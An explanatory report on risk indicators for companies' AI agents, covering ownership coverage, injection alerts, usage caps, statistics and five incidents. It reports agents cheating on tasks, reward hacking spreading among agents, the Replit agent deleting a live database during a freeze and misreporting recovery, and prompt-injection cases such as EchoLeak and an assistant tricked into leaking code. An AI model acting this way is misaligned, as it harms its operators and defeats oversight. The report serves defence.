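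### How often this happens without an attacker

OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, partly because of this kind of problem, according to press reports (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Since OpenAI had commercial reasons to release the model, the decision is good evidence that the company took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how often the model would have overstepped at a customer's company.

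Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the firm launched in early December, provides rates. Its "reward hacking" test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, as Faisal explains. Nobody attacks the agent. These are some of the results for the 20 models:

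| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. Gray Swan repeated each scenario variant only five times, and the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it isn't entirely independent of the companies it ranks.

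The 0.8% rate does not imply 400 cases of cheating a month across the company's 50,000 runs. The company's tasks may offer more or fewer tempting shortcuts than Gray Swan's, and some kinds of cheating, such as tampering with a score, have no obvious equivalent in paying invoices. As in the injection tests, the average can also be low even if the model nearly always fails in one scenario.

A model's resistance to attack is a poor guide to whether it will stay within its task. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's prompt injection test. Yet Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, although Anthropic had warned that the new model was more likely to follow some malicious instructions. A company that changes models is therefore likely to see its injection results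 and its rate of unauthorised actions change independently.

Some of the difference between models seems to come from how developers train them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that UK AISI concluded from cybersecurity tests that training techniques substantially shape cheating, and that capability alone doesn't explain it. Common tactics included searching online for the solutions and attacking systems outside the target. At an ordinary company, both would exceed the agent's authority for the task.

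The rate can also rise quickly when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

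Vaid found that in networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid measured cheating to pass an automated check, which is narrower than exceeding a task's authority, so the percentages may not carry over. But if unauthorised actions spread in a similar way, a low rate last month is weak reassurance about agents that share their work. The company would also need to remove bad examples from the shared record, because blocking the original action leaves them there for other agents to copy.

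User reports suggest that overstepping is also a common complaint outside laboratories. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, and its automatic classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about an agent that went too far than about one that did its job. The number of ordinary runs is also missing, so the reports can't be used to calculate a rate of overstepping.

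### Permissions that nobody uses

Agents often get broad access at launch because nobody knows exactly what they will need. Unnecessary permissions cause no visible trouble, whereas a missing one stops a pilot immediately. Ready-made tools can also do more than the agent needs. OWASP gives the example of a developer who wants an agent to read documents and picks a tool that can also modify and delete them. In another example, a team tries a tool during development and switches to a better one, but the agent can still use the old one.

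OWASP also describes an assistant that summarises a person's email using a tool that can send messages too. A malicious email tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. Read-only access would have prevented this. Limiting the number of messages the assistant could send would only have reduced the damage, and OWASP says the same of rate limits and monitoring in general. The unused permission to send email was therefore a warning the company could have acted on before the attack, when measures of consumption and unauthorised actions both looked normal.

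A lower percentage of unused permissions doesn't always mean lower risk. Suppose the invoice agent holds 40 permissions and has used 10 of them in the last 90 days, so 75% are unused. If it then wrongly deletes a supplier's record, using an eleventh permission, the rate improves to 72.5%. If the company instead gives the agent 20 more permissions and it uses them all, the rate falls from 75% to 50%, although the agent can now do more.

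The choice of a 90-day period also affects the rate. A shorter period makes more permissions look unnecessary, since an agent may need some only at the end of the financial year, while a longer one gives permissions left over from a pilot more time to cause trouble. The company could remove a doubtful permission and see whether anything breaks, which is reasonable for access to a meeting calendar but less so for the ability to reverse a mistaken payment.

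Counting powerful permissions avoids some of these difficulties. Of the 6,300 unused permissions at the fictional company, perhaps 90 allow an agent to send money, delete records or change suppliers' bank details. Removing those 90 would lower the percentage only from 75% to 74.7%, but would reduce the blast radius more than removing thousands of permissions to read calendars. If an agent needs a powerful permission once or twice a year, the company can issue it for that task and let it expire afterwards, in line with OpenAI's advice to require a new grant or stronger approval for sensitive actions.

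## Should the target be 100%, and how are the other limits set?

A target of 100% makes sense for identity coverage, at least for agents that can do serious damage. Injection alerts and flagged runs have no equivalent target, because a lower count can mean either fewer problems or a less sensitive detector. A company needs to know the usual range for each and investigate readings outside it. APRA wants defined triggers but leaves companies to choose the numbers, and the few published numbers are based on opinion.

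### The case for 100%

Roval AI's *Executive dashboards for agent oversight*, which reads like a vendor's guide, sets a target that 100% of agents have a named, active owner. It rates 95% to 99% as amber and anything lower as red. At red, the company should stop deploying new agents until the existing ones have owners.

The best argument for a 100% target is that one agent can cause a very large loss. At the fictional company with 420 known agents, a 99% target would allow four to go unmapped. If each can pay out $50,000 a day, the company could lose $200,000 a day through agents nobody answers for, and good records on the other 416 wouldn't reduce that loss.

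The security team can also shut an agent down much faster if it has an owner. When a key leaks, the team needs to know what the agent does, what will stop working if they revoke the key, and who can approve revoking it. A competent owner can answer these questions in one phone call. Otherwise, the team may spend days searching logs, or may hesitate to revoke the key because the agent could be running the payroll.

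Naming an owner also takes little effort. Going from 99% to 100% here means finding a responsible person for four more agents, whereas for some other targets, such as keeping a website online, the last 1% can be extremely expensive. If nobody will take responsibility for an agent, the company should probably switch it off.

### The case against

The easiest way to reach 100% is to weaken the test so that an agent passes just by being listed in the register. Even with a strict test, the target excludes the roughly 180 agents that the company has not found.

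The target can also discourage people from looking for missing agents. In the earlier example, finding 100 of them cut coverage to 84%, which is red on Roval AI's scale. Red would lead to a freeze on new agents, so a team that wants to keep deploying would learn to search less.

Roval AI sets a separate target of 0% for "shadow" agents and recommends searching for more if the share exceeds 3%. But a company that never looks for shadow agents will report 0% and keep its green rating. Roval AI calls its thresholds "starting points, not universal standards", which is fair, and it gives no evidence for choosing 95% over 90% or 98%.

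### Seven new agents a day

Whether 100% is achievable depends on how the company registers agents. Suppose staff set up seven new agents every day, and mapping each one takes three days. At any moment the agents from the last three days are still waiting:

unmapped agents = new agents per day × days to map each one = 7 × 3 = 21

That is 5% of 420, so coverage stays at 95% even if everyone follows the process. The table assumes the company retires agents as fast as it adds them, which keeps the total at 420.

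| New agents a day | Days to map each one | Unmapped at any time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 21 | 95% |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 98% |
| 14 | 3 | 42 | 90% |
| 7 | 0 (mapped before they get credentials) | 0 | 100% |

Only a rule that no agent receives credentials before registration brings the number to zero. Faster mapping would help, but telling staff to try harder won't change these figures.

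If the company never retired any agents, coverage would improve by itself. After 100 days there would be 1,120 agents, and the same 21 waiting for registration would be less than 2% of them. The board would see coverage rise from 95% to 98%, although registration was as slow as before and the company had 700 more agents to oversee.

The rule means staff now have to wait three days for a working agent. Some will let the agent use their own login instead, and the company may not find it. Registration therefore needs to be fast for harmless agents, perhaps a form that takes a few minutes, with slower checks for agents that can move money or delete records.

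### Age limits and tiers

Identity coverage of 95% could mean that the 21 uncovered agents arrived this week, or that nobody has looked at them since last year. A limit on the age of exceptions distinguishes the two cases.

The US government has used this approach for software flaws. CISA's *FY 2020 FISMA CIO Metrics* (2023), which federal agencies used to report on their security, counts critical flaws left unresolved for more than 30 days on the most valuable systems. For flaws one step less severe, the limit is 60 days. Finding new flaws doesn't worsen an agency's results if it fixes them in time.

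A company could similarly require staff to map every agent within seven days of finding it. Counting from the day of discovery avoids punishing people who search for agents. The register should also record when the agent first ran, since an agent found yesterday may have been paying invoices for a year. But an age limit alone is too lenient for the most dangerous agents, because an agent losing $50,000 a day would lose $350,000 in a week.

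Targets can also vary by risk. In fiscal year 2016, the US government's goal was strong authentication for 100% of federal users with privileged access and 85% of other federal users. Roval AI's targets for compliance reviews are 100% for high-risk agents and at least 90% for medium-risk ones. Similarly, the trade publication Cloud Wars says the number of software patches means little unless you know how critical the systems are.

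| Target | What breaches it at the fictional company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of known agents | Any unmapped agent, however new or harmless | Rewards loose definitions and poor searches |
| No agent unmapped for more than seven days | An agent that someone has neglected | Lets a dangerous agent run for a week |
| 100% of the 40 high-impact agents, 90% of the other 380 | One high-impact agent, or more than 38 others | Teams can put an agent in the wrong tier |

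Most companies would do best to combine them. High-impact agents should get no credentials until they have an identity and an owner, and the rest can have an age limit. Someone outside the team that runs an agent should choose its tier. Similarly, CISA's metrics record a high-value system as not needing certain protections, such as encryption of stored data, only if the Department of Homeland Security or another independent party has concluded this.

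### A worked-out scheme from healthcare

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) has the most detailed set of thresholds. It proposes a framework for hospitals' AI agents with seven indicators and four maturity levels. To reach a level, a hospital must meet all seven thresholds for that level.

| Indicator | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Stated basis |
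|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | under 50% | 80% or more | 95% or more | 99% or more | Expert-derived |
| Median time to revoke credentials | over 30 days | 14 days or less | 7 days or less | 48 hours or less | Expert-derived |
| Tool calls logged | under 25% | 60% or more | 85% or more | 95% or more | Regulatory expectation |
| Agents running without active ownership or approval | over 20% | 10% or less | 5% or less | 2% or less | Simulation parameter |
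| Workflows limited to the patient data they need | under 40% | 60% or more | 80% or more | 95% or more | Regulatory expectation |
| Agents that have drifted from their approved set-up | over 30% | 15% or less | 8% or less | 3% or less | Assumption |
| Incidents per agent per month | over 0.15 | 0.10 or less | 0.05 or less | 0.02 or less | Expert-derived |

The thresholds leave gaps between levels. For example, a hospital where 65% of agents have owners is above Level 1 but below Level 2. The number of incidents allowed also grows with the fleet, so at 420 agents the top level would still allow about eight a month. The framework calls that level "optimized", but a board with low tolerance for harm might disagree.

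Prakash and colleagues then tested the framework in a simulation of three invented hospital organisations with 150, 400 and 800 beds, which started with 4, 10 and 22 agents and added more each month. Over six monthly steps, agents ran into random problems, such as facing a prompt injection (a base chance of 4% a month) or losing their owner (5%). Each organisation was tested under four conditions: no governance, a register only, a generic approach based on NIST's AI risk framework, and the full proposed framework. They ran each combination of organisation and condition 1,000 times, for 12,000 runs in total.

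The full framework produced 56% to 63% fewer incidents than no governance, but Prakash and colleagues chose both the event rates and how many problems each form of governance would detect. They gave the full framework detection rates of 78% to 92%, against 25% to 50% for the generic approach, so the full framework was very likely to do better. Its advantage remained when they changed the event rates and the growth in agents, but depended much more on how well they assumed staff would adopt the framework. When adoption stalled partway, there were 0.186 incidents per agent per month instead of 0.111.

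The simulation can't show whether 99% ownership is safer than 95%. Even with the full framework, only 18% to 21% of runs reached Level 2, and none went higher. The middle-sized organisation finished with owners for 89.4% of its agents on average. It had only about 20 agents, so a single missing owner would have put it at 95%, and it could have reached 99% only if every agent had an owner.

The share of agents without active ownership or approval also did not reliably predict incidents. With no governance, its correlation with the next month's incidents was 0.60 at the middle-sized organisation but about −0.5 at the largest. Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that the results were mixed and that nobody has calibrated the model against real hospitals.

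One of their assumptions is still useful for setting a target. If 5% of agents lose their owners each month because people leave or change jobs, the fictional company will have to replace 21 owners a month. If finding a replacement takes ten days, about seven agents will lack an owner at any time. A rule about registration can't prevent this, so the company also needs to reassign agents before employees leave, just as it collects their laptops.

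### Why alerts and usage need a band

According to *From stoplight reports to time series* (2017), a hospital chief executive congratulated the head of infection control because monthly MRSA infections had fallen from four to two. A couple of months later they rose back to four, and the chief executive demanded an explanation. Both changes could easily have been chance.

Control charts help people avoid this mistake. They were first developed in factories, and hospitals now use them. *Making data count The Essentials*, a guide for Britain's National Health Service (NHS), explains how to draw one. The analyst plots the readings in order, draws a line at their average, and adds two more lines, called process limits, one above the average and one below. The distance of the limits from the average depends on how much the readings usually change from one to the next. If nothing unusual is happening,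 about 99% of readings should fall between the limits.

Suppose the fictional company gets an average of 2,400 injection alerts a week, and the count typically changes by 150 from one week to the next. The usual formula multiplies that change by 2.66:

limits = 2,400 ± 2.66 × 150 = about 2,000 and 2,800

A week with 2,700 alerts needs no special explanation, but a week with 3,000 or 1,500 does. A count as low as 1,500 may mean that someone has disconnected the detector from some of the agents, yet it would count as a success under a target of "fewer than 2,000 alerts".

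Smaller changes can also be signals if they persist. The Clinical Excellence Commission's *Statistical process control chart*, from New South Wales, Australia, recommends investigating when seven readings in a row are on the same side of the average, or when five in a row rise or fall. If each reading were equally likely to be above or below the average, the chance of seven in a row above it would be 1 in 128.

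*Making data count* recommends at least 15 readings for a chart, and NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts* recommends 20 for this type. Collecting that many monthly readings would take well over a year, and the company would probably have changed its models and detectors several times by then. Weekly readings would take only four or five months. The security team should therefore draw the chart from weekly counts, even if the board sees it only once a quarter. It should also recalculate the limits after a change to the detector moves the count to a different level.

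Large counts can cause a different problem by making the limits too narrow. A common formula assumes each event is independent, which would put the limits for 2,400 alerts at about 2,250 and 2,550. Real alerts tend to arrive in clusters, for instance when hundreds of employees receive the same newsletter, so many ordinary weeks would fall outside those limits. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* shows the same problem in 20 weeks of NHS emergency data, with more than 260,000 visits a week. The standard limits for the share of patients seen within four hours are only about 0.12 percentage points either side of the average, so most weeks appear abnormal. With limits based on the actual change between weeks, no week does.

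The same method works for runs above a consumption limit, provided the limit stays fixed. The company expects about 500 flagged runs a month, so it would meet or miss a target of "fewer than 500" more or less at random. Management would celebrate or investigate when nothing had changed. The company would miss a target of 300 every month until someone changed how the agents work.

Traffic-light colours hide this, and can also hide a real decline. *Making data count* gives the example of a therapy service with a target of treating at least 75% of patients within six weeks. Its rate fell from 87.8% in April 2022 to 75.0% in November, but every month was rated green.

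Boards seldom get the information they need to spot these errors. *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures* (Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues, 2017) examined board papers from 30 English hospital trusts. Only 88 of the 589 charts about quality and safety (15%) gave any indication of the role of chance. In *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a study of eight Australian public hospitals, many interviewees were concerned about red and orange flags that came from unrealistic targets. One described a board alarmed by a change that was only normal variation.

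However, the band shows only what is usual, which may not be acceptable. A company that loses money to fraudulent invoices at a steady rate would have a stable chart, so it still needs fixed triggers for completed payments.

### No successes in 300 tests

A related problem is that zero successes in injection tests don't prove that the true success rate is zero. Suppose the security team plants 300 harmless test injections, with every safeguard switched on, and none leads to an unauthorised action. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance that all 300 would fail would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

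Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three:

highest plausible rate after *n* tests with no successes = 3 ÷ *n*

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which yields 0.99% for 300 tests. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the rule when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect.

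Some agent researchers now report such limits. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested agents that manage computer networks. With no defence, the attack led to an unsafe action in 82.5% of scenarios. With a "policy gate", there were no unsafe actions in 240 scenarios, but the benchmark gives an upper limit of 1.58%. (The rule of three would give 1.25%. The benchmark uses a slightly more cautious method.)

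The fictional company receives 1,200 malicious items a year, so a 1% rate would mean 12 unauthorised effects a year, and 300 clean tests are compatible with that rate. If the rate were one completed effect per 1,200 malicious items, as in the earlier example, all 300 tests would come back clean 78% of the time. To rule out an average of more than one effect a year, the company would need 3,600 clean tests.

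The tests also have to be varied and cover the right agents. Three hundred copies of one email are closer to one test than to 300. If only 10 of the 300 tests involved the invoice agent, the success rate for that agent could be up to 26% under the exact formula. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends considering how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a zero. A team that checks for unauthorised payments but not for disclosed records could report a zero even if records were disclosed.

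*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each tested query is to produce the bad behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more queries. The forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. This is promising for model developers, but few companies that only use agents are likely to do it themselves.

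The rule of three also applies to quiet periods. If serious incidents are independent, a year without one is consistent with an underlying average of up to three a year, so a board that loosens its limits after one good year may be mistaking luck for lower risk.

### How targets distort the numbers

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reworded the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The idea is now better known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

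*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The examples in the last column are from the fictional company.

| Variant | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the best score also picks luck | Managers copy the subsidiary with the fewest flagged runs, which only had a quiet month |
| Extremal | The link between the number and the goal fails at extreme values | Going from 60% to 90% coverage gives agents real owners, but the last 10% get whatever name is handy |
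| Causal | Someone changes the number without changing what it should reflect | The security team raises the alert threshold, so alerts fall but attacks don't |
| Adversarial | People with other goals exploit the number | A manager with a bonus for coverage relabels unmapped agents as "scripts" |

Relabelling is probably the easiest of these. If the manager relabels the 21 unmapped agents as scripts, coverage becomes 399 out of 399, or 100%, and the agents keep their access. This may not even feel dishonest to the manager, since the line between an agent and a script that uses a language model is blurry.

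Nominal owners are harder to spot. An IT manager listed as the owner of 150 agents can't know what most of them do. The register would show full coverage, but during an incident the security team would call the listed owner and learn that they had never heard of the agent.

Rewards can make a problem worse. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began breeding cobras to collect the money. Similarly, a company that pays staff for every unregistered agent they report could end up with more agents.

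*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. Assigning nominal owners looks like the weak form, since it wastes time but doesn't make the agents more dangerous. Punishing teams for the agents they discover looks like the strong form, because it leads teams to hide agents. The proof doesn't cover identity coverage specifically, but a board ought to worry about this kind of extreme difference when a few agents can lose far more than the rest.

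### Making the numbers harder to game

Fixed definitions help most when the people being measured don't control them. In CISA's metrics, the White House budget office uses its own data to supply the denominator for the most valuable systems, so an agency can't improve its percentage by leaving out a system. But each agency sets its own pass mark for phishing exercises, so it could raise its pass rate with an easier test.

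At a company, internal audit could approve the definition of an agent and keep the list of anything that teams have reclassified.

Independent sampling finds problems that definitions miss. An auditor could call 20 randomly chosen owners and ask what their agent does and how they would switch it off. If five can't answer, roughly 10% to 50% of all owners are nominal. Even if all 20 answer well, up to 14% could still be nominal, according to the exact formula behind the rule of three. The calls take an afternoon and still give much better evidence than the register.

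The company should also pair each number with a second one that would get worse if someone gamed the first. The NHS guide calls the second number a balancing measure.

| Number in the report | Easy way to improve it on paper | Paired measure |
|---|---|---|
| Identity coverage | Relabel agents or stop searching | Unregistered agents found in an independent search |
| Injection alerts | Raise the detector's threshold | Share of planted test injections that the detector flags |
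| Runs above the consumption limit | Split a long run into several short ones | Total cost per correctly completed task |

A determined manager could game both numbers in a pair, but doing so takes more effort and usually more people. The company can also weaken the motive for gaming by not tying bonuses to these figures. It could instead reward teams for fixing problems on time, including problems that made their own numbers look worse.

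## Do these indicators track harm?

An indicator can be a poor warning even if nobody has gamed it. The three indicators track harm only if they get worse before a loss, or if companies with bad readings lose more than companies with good ones. To examine the first, a director can take a real incident and work out what a report on the month before it would probably have contained. Testing the second would take data from many companies.

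The five incidents below had different causes, and one led to no known loss. None of the companies has published its agent indicators for the period, so most of the readings are inferences from how each incident happened.

### Stolen keys

Drift is Salesloft's chatbot for sales enquiries. Companies put it on their websites and connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. In August 2025 an intruder stole the tokens that Drift used for those connections, exported data from numerous companies over about ten days, and searched the data for passwords and keys, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), who investigated the thefts for Google. CyberScoop reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

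One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which published a timeline of the intrusion, precise to the second (Cloudflare, 2025). The intruder first logged in on 12 August, spent several days exploring, and on 17 August copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about it on 23 August. The stolen text included customers' contact details and whatever they had pasted into support requests. Cloudflare replaced all 104 of its access tokens that appeared in the text and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

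Cloudflare's identity coverage for July would probably have counted the Drift chatbot as a mapped agent. It had its own Salesforce user account, which Cloudflare later disabled, and somebody was presumably responsible for it as a tool on the company's website. The intruder would have triggered no injection alerts, because someone who had stolen the chatbot's key didn't need to trick it. Usage would also have looked normal, since the data thefts hadn't begun.

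Even the August figures might not have reflected the theft. The intruder connected to Salesforce directly rather than through the chatbot, so a rate of excessive chatbot runs would not have included the theft. The intruder also looked up Salesforce's request limits, which Cloudflare thinks was a way to avoid detection.

The danger had been growing for months at the vendor, where no customer's indicators could have reflected it. Salesloft said the intruder had been in its GitHub account, where it stores code, between March and June, according to SecurityWeek.

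A review of unused permissions might have helped identify the risk. If the chatbot created support cases but never exported them in bulk, the review would have listed bulk export as an unneeded permission. But the fictional company has 6,300 unused permissions, so someone would still have had to notice this one and see why it mattered.

The same attack failed at the identity company Okta, which also used Drift. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the intruder tried a stolen token, but Okta accepted connections to its Salesforce records only from approved network addresses. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that the company found a "short burst of attempts" from outside the approved range. Okta uses the incident to promote an industry standard it supports, but the restriction that blocked the intruder is a feature of Salesforce. Many companies don't set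 such restrictions because the work is manual and slow, and some software vendors don't offer them.

Okta and Cloudflare could easily have had the same identity coverage, alert count and usage in July. The difference between them was a setting that none of the three indicators records. Okta was also a customer of Gainsight, another connected product, when thieves stole tokens from it that October, and it escaped again, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*.

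Identity coverage more plausibly tracks harm in the case of SpyCloud, a former Salesloft customer that the thieves also reached. Trend Micro, a security vendor, infers that nobody properly deactivated SpyCloud's token when its contract ended. A monthly check on owners might well have found a connection to a product the company had stopped buying, provided the connection was on the register.

Thieves can also steal keys to use services that the victim pays for. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes criminals who run AI models on companies' accounts and resell the access, a practice that Google's researchers call LLMJacking. One supplier of stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and this usage directly harmed the victim, who was left with nearly $1 million in charges.

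That comes to about $2 a call and at least $125,000 an hour, so there was very little time to notice a trend. The previous month's consumption was probably normal. In a similar case, a group collected keys from public code repositories and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts.

Identity coverage wouldn't have helped much either, because it counts agents, not keys. A key left over from an old experiment belongs to no agent on the register, so it can't lower the percentage. Calls that thieves make with a stolen key bypass the company's own agent software, so the share of excessive runs could stay at 1% while the bill reached a million dollars. A company that measured spending at the AI provider would have seen the increase within the hour. If the provider had enforced a limit of $20,000 a day, the thieves would have hit it in about ten minutes.

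### Losses with no attacker

Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates security incidents, describes a financial services company whose AI agent corrected anomalies in the company's accounts and could read and change its billing databases (*AI risk and resilience*, 2026). The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to reformat the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the record, made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, and disrupted live transactions (Churchill, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, 2026). Pogorelec's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) also covers the Mandiant report.

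The agent was an official project with access to important systems, so it probably had an owner and an identity. There was no injection to detect. Usage in the previous month was probably normal, because the loop began and ended within an hour.

The figure for the month of the incident would hardly have been more useful, because the loop would have added only one to about 500 flagged runs. A much cheaper accident would also have added one. For example, *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, discovered that an agent had wasted $1,000 in tokens over a weekend.

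An enforced cap of $500 a run would have halted the agent after about 150 calls, in well under a minute, because the calls cost about $3.30 each and came at a rate of at least four a second. Churchill also concludes that the company needed a limit that stops an agent, rather than another dashboard. The cap would certainly have limited the computing bill, but it might not have prevented other harm. Nobody has published the cost of the disrupted transactions, and an agent that can write to a billing database could do damage with its first few calls.

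The Replit incident involved even fewer commands. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. On about the ninth day, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. The agent then said the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin got it back.

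Identity coverage was almost as good as it could be, at least for ownership, because there was only one agent and Lemkin, its obvious owner, had spent more than 100 hours working with it. Nobody attacked the agent, so there were no injections to detect. Its token use was presumably heavy, but only because Lemkin wanted a lot of work done. A report on the previous month would have been blank anyway, because the project was less than two weeks old.

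This is nevertheless the one incident of the five where a version of an indicator may have given a real warning. SaaStr says the agent kept changing code during freezes, despite eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr does not date each warning, but if some came before the deletion, a daily count of actions outside the agent's authority would have shown that the agent was ignoring its limits and had access to live data. Lemkin already knew this because he was typing the warnings, and he needed a barrier that worked without the agent's cooperation. SaaStr says that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze at the time, and that the app used a single database for both testing and live data.

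Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating test databases from live ones. That separation reduces the damage the next mistake can do, regardless of the agent's usage.

The incident also shows how unreliable records of harm can be. SaaStr lost about 2,400 records on the day of the deletion but later recovered them all, losing only working time. Yet the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor, refers to permanent data loss. AI software wrote at least the entry's summary. A researcher who compared companies' indicators with entries like this one could not be sure that either was accurate.

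### A flaw with no known victims

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can read a user's email and documents. The security firm Aim Security found that an attacker could email instructions that made Copilot leak private information without the user clicking anything. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft classed the flaw as critical, and it scored 9.3 out of 10 on the usual severity scale. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

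Aim reported the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025, and it became public in June (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*). ValueTheMarkets' *Microsoft Addresses Critical EchoLeak Vulnerability in M365 Copilot AI* reports that Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers by May, so customers had nothing to install. It also says Aim's demonstration got past Microsoft's safeguards against injection.

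A customer's alert count for the flaw would therefore probably have been zero, whether nobody tried the attack that month or somebody stole every contract in the company. Identity coverage would not have changed, because Copilot was an approved product and the flaw had nothing to do with who owned it. Answering a question doesn't count as excessive usage. All three indicators could have been green during the at least four months when customers had a serious flaw in a tool with access to their documents.

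It's arguable whether this counts against the indicators. If they are meant to predict losses, green was correct, since there is no known loss. But a key risk indicator is supposed to track exposure, and by that standard a good one should have been red, because customers were exposed whether or not anyone took advantage.

Willison had been warning about systems that have access to private data, read text that an attacker can supply, and can send data out. A customer could have counted how many of its AI tools had all three properties without knowing about EchoLeak, and that count would have included Copilot.

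Pogorelec reports that Mandiant's testers found a similar weakness at a client company. They persuaded an internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test, and it copied sensitive code to an outside GitHub account they controlled. The company had approved GitHub, so the destination looked legitimate. The testers did no harm, but a thief could have done the same thing with the assistant's ordinary permissions.

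### The five incidents side by side

The table shows each indicator's probable value for the month before the incident. A dagger (†) marks an inference. "None" under injection alerts means no alerts connected with the incident, since a detector would still have raised its usual false alarms.

| Incident | Known loss | Identity coverage | Injection alerts | Excessive usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift tokens, at Cloudflare | Text of support cases, including 104 access tokens | High, with Drift mapped† | None† | Normal consumption; bulk export perhaps listed as an unused permission† |
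| Stolen AI keys | Nearly $1 million in charges | Unaffected, because it counts agents and not keys† | None† | Normal† |
| Runaway accounting agent | About $50,000 in charges; disrupted transactions | High, with the agent mapped† | None† | Normal† |
| Replit agent, at SaaStr | Working time; SaaStr recovered the data | No reading, as the project was nine days old; an obvious owner† | No reading; none likely† | No reading; unauthorised changes perhaps visible day by day† |
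| EchoLeak, at a Copilot customer | None known | Unaffected† | None† | Normal† |

Probably none of the monthly readings would have given a clear warning, partly because the incidents happened too quickly. The accounting agent's loop, the theft of AI credit and the deletion at SaaStr each took less than a day, and a monthly figure is no use as a warning of something that starts and finishes between two reports. The Drift theft was slower, with the intruder in Cloudflare's records for more than four days before the main export. That was long enough for an alert about a login from an unfamiliar location to help, but too short for a monthly report to be useful.

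The injection column is empty partly because four of the five incidents involved no malicious text, so an injection detector had nothing to catch at any stage from attempt to effect. Injection alerts would have looked more useful with a different set of incidents. Mandiant reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP used prompt injection against coding assistants and AI security scanners this spring, in a campaign that also involved stealing credentials for AI services. A detector might have caught some of that activity.

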